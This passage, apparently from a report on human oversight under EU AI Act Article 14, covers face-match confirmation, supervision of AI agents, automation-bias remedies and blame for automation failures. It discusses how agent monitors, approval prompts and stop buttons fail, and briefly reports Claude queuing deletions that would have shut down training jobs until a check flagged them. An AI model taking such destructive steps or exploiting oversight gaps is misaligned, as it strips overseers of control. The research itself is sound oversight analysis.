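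Two blind reviewers will often disagree, and Article 14(5) has no tie-break rule. It requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so a casino might argue that two out of three is enough. Suppose the casino sends every disagreement to a third employee, who has the same error rates as the first two and whose mistakes are independent of theirs.

| Procedure | False matches that get through, out of 100 | True matches blocked, out of 100 |
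|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20 | 10 |
| Two must agree | 4 | 19 |
| Third person settles disagreements | 10.4 | 2.8 |

Three people do better than one on both measures, and the third needs to check only about a quarter of the matches if half are true and half are false. Compared with requiring two people to agree, letting a third person break ties saves many true matches but more than doubles the number of wrongful stops. It is hard to say whether that respects the purpose of Article 14(5), which is to protect people from the consequences of a false identification. A manager who kept asking more employees until two of them said yes would satisfy the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. A casino that uses a tie-break should at least set the procedure in advance and record every rejection.

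Doctors who read mammograms in pairs face the same choice between acting when either says "yes" and acting only when both do, but there a "yes" leads to more tests that might save a life. If each reader independently misses 20% of cancers, recalling every woman whom either reader flags would miss 4%, while recalling only those whom both flag would miss 36%. The first rule also means more needless tests for healthy women, which is why a programme might have a third reader settle disagreements. Even strong evidence that double reading finds more cancers wouldn't directly show that having two people confirm a face match reduces harm, because the rule for handling disagreements is different and the worse mistake in face matching is a false match, not a missed one.

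### Manual review in the technical standards

ISO/IEC 9868 defines manual review as human intervention to reach a biometric decision. It requires at least two measures to limit the effects of identification errors. Trained operators must monitor the system's results and adjudicate its decisions. There must also be a process for confirming low-confidence matches, such as checking the person's identity documents.

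Neither measure requires two people to examine the same match, so an organisation could carry out both and still break Article 14(5). The document check has an advantage over a second checker because it adds new evidence. Two employees may both mistake a man for his brother, but his passport will have a different first name. But somebody has to stop him and ask for it. That request is arguably already an action based on the identification, so under Article 14(5) the casino would need two confirmations before making it.

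The document check in ISO/IEC 9868 is also triggered by low confidence, so the brothers might not trigger it if their score is very high. The standard recommends designing systems so that operators can understand the scores, preferably as an expected rate of false matches. This would help an employee see that even a high score can be wrong. But if the casino shows both employees the score before they have compared the faces, the score could persuade them to accept the same wrong match.

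A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, deals with the two-person rule more directly. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the English version in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings in section 5.8, on remote biometric identification, include "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" and "Manual reviewer competency requirements", as well as headings on the review process, the interface and documentation.

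The heading on independence suggests that the drafters want a system or procedure to secure it, and not just a promise by the people involved. The heading doesn't specify whether the checkers must answer without seeing each other's answers or only use separate log-ins. The difference matters a great deal if the final text becomes a harmonised standard, because the casino's supplier would then have little reason to build anything stricter than the standard requires.

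## Overseeing AI agents that act in many steps

The casino's employees can study a photograph for as long as they need, because nobody approaches the visitor until they answer. Someone overseeing an AI agent often has much less time. An agent is a system that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out itself, using tools such as email, databases and calendars. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act has no category for agents but still covers them, because its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". One of the paper's examples is a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. It would be high-risk, like the supermarket chain's ranking tool.

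Suppose the chain buys such an agent and lets it send the emails too. The recruiter used to receive a ranking of 400 applicants and choose 20 to invite. Now the agent reads the applications, books 20 interviews and rejects the other 380 applicants by itself. At three actions per applicant, it takes 1,200 actions, perhaps within ten minutes. The recruiter would need ten hours to spend 30 seconds on each action.

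Small risks add up over so many actions. If each of the 1,200 actions independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70). Some of that harm is permanent. The chain can apologise to an applicant it wrongly rejected, but by then she may have taken another job.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

The recruiter could approve each action, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. The table shows which of the abilities listed in Article 14(4) she could use in each case.

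| Form of oversight | What she sees | How much time she has | Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed action and a short description of it | As much as her workload allows, because the agent waits | (d), refusing an output, if she understands the request |
| Watching and interrupting | A running log, or alerts about unusual actions | Seconds, or none if the action is very fast | (a), monitoring for anomalies, and (e), stopping the system |
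| Reviewing afterwards | The results and a record of the steps | Hours or days, but the actions may have taken effect | (a), and (d) for whatever she can still reverse |

In every case she also needs to remain aware of automation bias (b) and interpret what she sees correctly (c).

In theory, a recruiter has the most control over an AI agent when she approves each action. But she might get the request "Send rejections to 180 applicants who lack the required experience?" without having read the applications. The agent wrote that summary, so if it misunderstood foreign diplomas, the summary repeats the mistake.

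Steps that are each reasonable can also combine to cause harm. The agent might ask to open an applicant's medical note to book an accessible room, and later ask to send the store manager a summary of each candidate. The recruiter could sensibly approve both requests without realising that the summary now includes the medical note. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system that pauses before high-risk actions and shows the reviewer the relevant earlier steps. It treats this pause as a direct way to implement Article 14, but warns that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

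### How people use a coding agent

The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A coding agent is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, so Claude Code's users are not Article 14 overseers, but they face the same stream of requests. By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

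Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This could mean that they click without reading, but Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would also approve. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the 30 that users reject might include all five or none. An approval rate, like an override rate, therefore doesn't show whether people intervene when they should.

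Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. They may think harder about a plan because they can compare it with what they wanted. But they may also reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, whereas a command to list the files in a folder gives them little to object to. The difference in rejection rates is a reason to test whether people supervise better when they approve larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show that they do.

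The 97% figure also excludes requests that users have chosen not to see. About 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

An earlier Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people give agents more control as they gain experience. According to a summary in Learn Anthropic's *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

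That might be a better way to supervise. It might also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The Decoder lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons people let the agent run longer. None of these figures show whether the interruptions prevented mistakes.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study, which gives much better evidence than the approval rate. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

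The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
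| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' check to auto mode would have made almost no difference, because the testers missed most of the same commands. They caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is what one would expect from research on monitoring and rare errors. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

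Anthropic sells this product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted database, so developers at work may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they would have to catch more than three times as many as the testers did to reach half. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

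Figures from real use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

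In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's results, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

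### Watching, and taking over

With auto mode on, the user moves from approving actions ("in the loop") to monitoring them ("on the loop"). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. This is convenient, but a user who returns after an hour has to find out what the agent has done before she can judge what it proposes to do next.

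Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is sensible, but it means the user takes over when the agent has run into difficulty and she has not been following its work, the situation Bainbridge described in 1983.

If the recruiter tried to watch continuously instead, she couldn't read the log fast enough, let alone judge the actions, because an agent that takes 1,200 actions in ten minutes takes two every second. Alerts are more realistic. The system might notify her if it rejects 20 people with foreign diplomas in a row, but only if somebody thought of that problem when setting them up. An alert about an email that has already gone out would also come too late for her to stop it.

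### What a stop button does halfway through a task

The "stop" button in Article 14(4)(e) has to leave the system in a safe state. A safe state is much harder to define for an agent than for a metal-cutting machine, which may be safe once its blade stops moving.

Suppose the recruiter realises after four minutes that the agent is rejecting everyone with a foreign diploma, and she presses the stop button. By then the agent has sent 150 of the 380 rejections and booked 12 of the 20 interviews. Stopping it prevents the other 230 rejections but doesn't retract the 150 already sent. Someone then has to find out which applicants received which message, which could be difficult if the agent kept its list only in temporary memory and lost it when it stopped.

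Stopping an agent partway through a task can even cause harm. If the agent was moving interviews to a new calendar, it may have deleted the old entries without creating the new ones, and a dozen applicants could arrive at a store where nobody expects them. Letting the agent finish the move first might have been safer.

The button also has to stop any work the agent has passed on to other programs. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, working inside the company, tried to end a large number of running processes and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Once an agent has queued such deletions, they might go ahead even if a person stops the agent.

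A provider has to prepare for a safe stop before the agent starts. It could hold emails in an outbox for an hour, group linked changes so that either all or none take effect, and keep a record that lets staff undo completed steps. The contents list that DIN published for the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for the transition to a safe state, and a stop button alone covers at most one of these.

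### Reviewing the work afterwards

Review afterwards is most useful when the work hasn't yet affected anyone. Programmers often let an agent work on a copy of their code and propose the result as a "pull request", which somebody can examine before adding it to the main version. The recruiter could similarly have the agent prepare every email and booking but send nothing until she has checked them. She would see the results together, so she could notice that the agent planned to reject all the applicants with foreign diplomas.

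People don't always use this opportunity. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests that projects on the software platform GitHub accepted in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on the platform. The sample is small, and some developers may have read the code before submitting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human reviewer refusing a harmful change from an agent the institute was testing. The institute warned that in several cases, avoiding the worst outcomes had depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

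A reviewer also needs to know whether the agent has changed. An agent that stores memories between tasks may gradually behave differently, even if nobody updates it. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules. Without these, the provider may be unable to tell whether an odd result reflects random variation or a lasting change, and the recruiter is even less able to judge.

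### Does Article 14 allow agents that nobody can follow?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about what Article 14 means for an agent whose work is too fast or complicated for anyone to follow while it runs. The article might allow the provider to sell the agent with some other kind of oversight, or it might require the provider to limit what the agent can do by itself until a person can oversee it.

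*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14(4) for "naively" assuming that overseers can understand a system's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. This criticism also supports the stricter interpretation, because if the Act requires people to be able to intervene, an agent that makes intervention impossible doesn't comply. Under Recital 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator.

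Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace, because the provider can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. They published this in April 2026, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so their conclusion will apply to recruitment agents from December 2027.

A more permissive reading is also possible, because the rule that oversight must match a system's autonomy implies that some high-risk systems will be quite autonomous. Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present. Baum and Laux argue that a person who monitors the system and can intervene ("on the loop") may protect people better than one who approves every action.

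Although these arguments show that nobody has to approve all 1,200 actions, they don't justify letting an agent act too fast for anyone to stop it. A person who learns of a rejection after the applicant has received it can no longer usefully override it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people do more oversight in advance, and argues that this is compatible with the abilities in Article 14(4). For example, the recruiter might bar the agent from ever rejecting anyone because of a foreign diploma, and limit it to 50 rejections a day. Willison similarly prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such limits don't depend on anyone's attention at the critical moment. But they cover only the problems that somebody foresaw, and Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use. The paper presents advance oversight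 as a complement to intervention during use.

The strict interpretation is more convincing where an agent can do serious, irreversible harm. In their own discussion of oversight, Nannini and colleagues link irreversible actions to real-time intervention. This wouldn't have to slow most of the recruitment agent's work much. The agent could read and sort applications at full speed, then wait for the recruiter before sending any rejections.

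Clause 5.2.4 of the draft standard is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which suggests the drafters expect that intervention will sometimes be impossible. It follows clauses on the reaction timeframe and on selecting and documenting oversight measures. The heading doesn't settle the dispute, because it could introduce either a duty to restrict such a system or permission to use alerts and later review instead. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard isn't specific to any sector, so the drafters may have been thinking of industrial controls that must react in milliseconds as well as agents that send emails. DIN records that the public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. The wording could still change.

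Much will depend on what counts as infeasible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. No person could react in time to a fault that damages a power grid in a fraction of a second. A recruiter also can't keep up with an agent that sends 380 rejections in ten minutes, but only because the provider built it without a pause.

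## Which designs and training improve oversight

If an AI recruitment agent pauses before sending rejections, the recruiter has time to check them, but she may still approve them all unread. Her employer and the software company can train her, change what she sees on screen or reorganise her job. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly in laboratories, and several reduced one kind of mistake but not another.

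### Warnings about automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier worried that companies would meet the AI Act's awareness duty by displaying a notice. Skitka tested something similar in a flight-simulator experiment for NASA, in which half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from their imperfect automated aid. The reminder made no difference to how many wrong instructions they followed.

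The students also received one of three kinds of training.

| What the trainers told them | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against their gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely on such aids too much, this leads to two typical errors, and checking prevents them | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors in a briefing led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed 43% of them. The difference between "could" and "must" may be due to chance. The explanation also didn't help students notice events that the aid had failed to announce. A similar briefing might make a caseworker more careful with a fraud alert, but it would probably do little for claims that the software should have flagged but didn't.

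Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests that knowing a machine makes mistakes isn't enough to stop people from following its wrong instructions. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time. Students estimated that they were right only 82% of the time, but still followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong ones. Students who thought the aid was less reliable followed fewer wrong instructions, which could mean that doubt leads people to check, or that people who check find more reasons to doubt.

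The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate". A reduction of a third is still worth having, but an employer shouldn't assume that the briefing has brought the problem under control.

### Practice with the system's failures

People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and suggested repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid announced all ten faults to one group but failed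 to announce two of them to the other.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It announced the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice. The study had few students, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

The gap had almost disappeared by the aid's next miss (22% and 18%). The students who had only heard about failures seem to have learned from the first one they experienced. Failure training may therefore prevent only one mistake in a control room, although one can be enough to cause a disaster. It could matter more in a benefits office, where a caseworker may never find out about her first mistake and so can't learn from it.

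The practice did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid reported a fault at the end but misdiagnosed it, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with similar rates in both groups. Most of them had not checked every relevant reading, but a fifth of them had seen everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor more closely when the aid reported no fault.

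So training has to include each important way a system fails. Overseers of the benefits algorithm need to practise on false alerts caused by missing wage records and on real fraud that the algorithm failed to flag. The EDPS recommends showing overseers a sample of failures and teaching them how to respond to the most common ones. Collecting realistic failures takes more work than running an hour of practice, and someone has to update the collection when the system changes.

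### Explanations

An explanation lets an overseer check the reasons for an output, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS cites Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study as evidence that explanations can increase overreliance. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

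*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If the benefits software displays the explanation that a claimant's "income pattern is inconsistent with the declaration", the caseworker has to assess the claim herself to check it. If the software shows the declaration next to the wage record, she can see in seconds that the record for March is blank.

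*AI Watchdog* cites other research with similar findings. People relied less on incorrect answers when an AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and showing the complete solution worked better still. In data analysis, people were better at verifying and steering an AI's work when they could see and edit its individual steps and assumptions.

Even a good explanation covers only what the system took into account. The benefits software's list of how it weighed each wage record would leave out any record that never loaded. The EDPS similarly notes that in unusual cases, a coherent explanation can hide the system's blind spots. Where overseers have no natural way to check a result, as with a credit score, the EDPS favours simple models whose steps a person can follow, such as decision trees. These may be less accurate, because more complex models often predict better.

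### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's recommendation, for instance by hiding the recommendation until the overseer has recorded her own answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

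The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that it can reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* says that forcing reduces overreliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. If an employer introduces one, staff are likely to ask for its removal, or to type any answer just to see the AI's recommendation.

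Later results are mixed. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were particularly ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. Physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer also did no better than those who saw the answer first. By contrast, *It makes you think* (2025) says that "provocations" help restore critical thinking when people do office work with AI. However, thinking critically about a draft report may not make someone better at spotting a wrong benefits decision.

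If the caseworker has to assess every claim before she sees the recommendation, the software saves her hardly any time. The office could ask her to do this for one claim in ten, or only where a mistake would cost someone their income. The EDPS suggests recording the reviewer's own decision before they see the software's output when time isn't critical, partly because this helps to detect automation bias. If the caseworker wrote "approve the claim" and then changed her mind after seeing the alert, her manager can find out whether the alert led her to fix a mistake or make one.

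### Confidence scores and uncertain cases

The EDPS wants automated systems to show confidence scores, so overseers know which outputs to examine most closely. An office could also use the scores to send only the uncertain cases to a person. The table uses invented figures for a caseworker with 100 hours to review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The software marks 200 recommendations as uncertain, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones.

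| | She reviews everything | She reviews only the uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each case | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Share of those cases that are wrong | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those errors she corrects | 40% | 75% |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 45 |
| Errors left | 60 | 55 |

More time should help the reviewer, and errors are three times as common in the smaller pile, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker. But forty errors never reach her, so she has to correct two-thirds of the errors she does see to match her earlier result.

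The result depends on how well the scores identify the errors. If the uncertain pile contained only 30 of the 100 errors, she would correct fewer than before even if she caught all 30. This could easily happen with the missing wage records. The software may assign a very high confidence score to its finding that a claimant hid his earnings precisely because its data doesn't show that a record is missing.

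The EDPS warns that a system may not detect the cases it handles unreliably, and that one which does may still not pass them to a person unless its designers built it to. It gives the example of a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict. This rule is safer than a general confidence score because it targets a known problem, but it also misses problems nobody has thought of. Reviewers could find some of these by also checking a random sample of the cases where the system was confident. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. These checks usually happen after the decision, so the claimant may already have lost money.

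Nobody looks at the other 800 recommendations before they take effect, so they would probably count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if they have serious consequences. An arrangement that improves oversight overall could therefore remove the human involvement that keeps those decisions outside the article. The office would then have to rely on one of the article's exceptions and give claimants the safeguards that come with it.

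### Accountability for the result

An overseer who expects to answer for her decisions has a reason to check them. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. But accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable.

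Accountability can also make a caseworker defer more to the AI system if she expects more blame for wrongly rejecting its recommendations than for wrongly approving them, so her manager has to ask about both. A senior colleague could reassess 20 of her 1,000 decisions, chosen at random. At half an hour each, this would take ten hours, but it would give the caseworker a reason to open the files she expects to approve.

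### Designing the overseer's job

Overseers may check too little because of the job itself, although many of these remedies assume that they would check more if someone reminded or pressed them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* explored this possibility in four workshops with 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

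Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, but soon realized they couldn't finish this way. Some felt bored, useless or frustrated. One participant checked only answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group.

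The participants then designed the screens they would have liked. All four groups wanted to sort or filter the answers so that they could concentrate on borderline or unusual ones. Two removed the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers, because these encouraged people to grade everything again. Participants also asked for confidence scores, reminders to take breaks and ways to discuss odd answers with colleagues. (One group called this feature the "Board of Shame".)

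The workshops are good evidence of what makes oversight unpleasant, but they didn't test whether the new screens would help anyone catch more errors. Participants liked checking the answers that were easiest or most fun, which aren't necessarily the ones the AI got wrong. Some of the design ideas could do harm. One group suggested a cartoon penguin that smiles at good answers, which might make the AI more persuasive. A single "finish" button for 82 grades would make it hard to show that a person had considered any one of them.

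The workshop participants found straightforward answers tedious and ambiguous ones more engaging, so it seems sensible to mix them. But people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments missed failures when they had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring, so employers should alternate monitoring with other work rather than assign both at once. The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited suggests switching tasks after about half an hour when little happens on the screen. The limit may be quite different for a caseworker, who is more active because she reads and decides claims.

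Feedback has better experimental support, since promising it to participants largely ended the loafing in Cymek's experiments. Airport security provides feedback through Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they found or missed them. The EDPS recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions. It says these benefit attention and learning but gives no figures. The method does address two known weaknesses of review work, that errors are rare and that reviewers seldom hear about the ones they miss.

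Better design and training will not help much if overseers are afraid to disagree with the system. The EDPS says that overseers need enough time, stable working conditions and freedom from explicit or implicit punishment for overriding it. It also reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited staff from changing the profiles because they feared scrutiny from above.

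Protecting caseworkers who reject an AI system's recommendations costs money. If each rejection takes a caseworker an extra 30 minutes, the office must lower her target, hire more staff or simplify the paperwork. Otherwise she will miss her target every time she does the job properly, and a promise not to punish her for rejections will be of little use.

### What the AI Act requires

Neither Article 14, on how providers design systems, nor Article 26, on how deployers use them, prescribes a particular remedy.

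| Remedy | Evidence | Position under Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining automation bias | A third fewer wrong instructions followed, but no fewer events missed | Closest to an explicit requirement, since overseers must be enabled to remain aware of the bias |
| Practice with failures | Far fewer people overlooked the first unannounced fault, with no effect on wrong diagnoses | Training is required, but not this kind |
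| Explanations | Help when they make checking easy, and can mislead otherwise | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs, by whatever means suit the system |
| Judging first | Mixed results | Permitted, not mentioned |
| Confidence scores and review of uncertain cases | Depends on whether the scores identify the errors | Permitted if the oversight is still effective, though the GDPR may restrict decisions nobody reviews |
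| Accountability and individual feedback | Mixed for accountability, encouraging for feedback | Not mentioned |
| Enough time and protection for overrides | Workplace cases and expert advice | Arguably part of "support" and "authority" |
| Task variety and limits on monitoring time | Workshops and older vigilance research | Not mentioned |

The Act is most specific about awareness of the bias, and the evidence supports explaining the bias properly but not giving a one-word prompt. The Act requires "training" without specifying practice with AI failures, so an employer could show its recruiters a half-hour video about AI and claim to have trained them. It doesn't mention individual feedback, although this is one of the more promising remedies and requires no change to the software.

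A regulator could improve oversight by using the existing text of Article 14(4)(a), which says that overseers must be enabled to understand a system's capacities and limits. The company that makes the CV tool could supply 30 real examples of the tool's errors for recruiters to practise on, including good applicants whom it ranked near the bottom. The company knows from its own tests where the tool goes wrong. The chain couldn't easily assemble such a set itself, because it never interviews the people at the bottom of the ranking.

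## Who is blamed: moral crumple zones and false reassurance

A recruiter who has never seen examples of her CV tool's mistakes will probably approve some of them under her own name. Her employer set her caseload and a software company built the tool, but a rejected applicant who complains will first hear that the recruiter approved the decision. Requiring human oversight therefore affects who is blamed for errors as well as how many occur.

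### The nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's argument starts with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They decided there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

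Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe, and designers had decided what the gauges would display, so their failures were human too. Elish observes that "human error" generally means a mistake by an operator, not a designer.

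In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could make the plane stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. His colleague pushed the other way, but the controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. The CNN story that Elish quotes didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors.

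Rules can produce this result without anyone intending it. Under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can have failed under the standards. Elish concludes that designers have spread control across the system while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

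The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display showed the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technicians couldn't have seen it. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

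Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. It is also debatable how little control people must have before it is unfair to blame them. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information and time to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours mainly watching a computer fly the plane, so it is less surprising that they flew badly without one.

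### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency but held back the brakes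 for a second, partly to give the driver time to take over. By then it couldn't prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that she was reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

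Several other safeguards might have saved Herzberg, and Vasquez controlled none of them.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber | Uber switched it off to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe |
| A second employee in the car | Uber | Uber had stopped using one about five months earlier |
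| Video of drivers at work | Uber | Supervisors rarely watched it |
| A safety check before road tests | Arizona | The state had no such approval process |

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019)).
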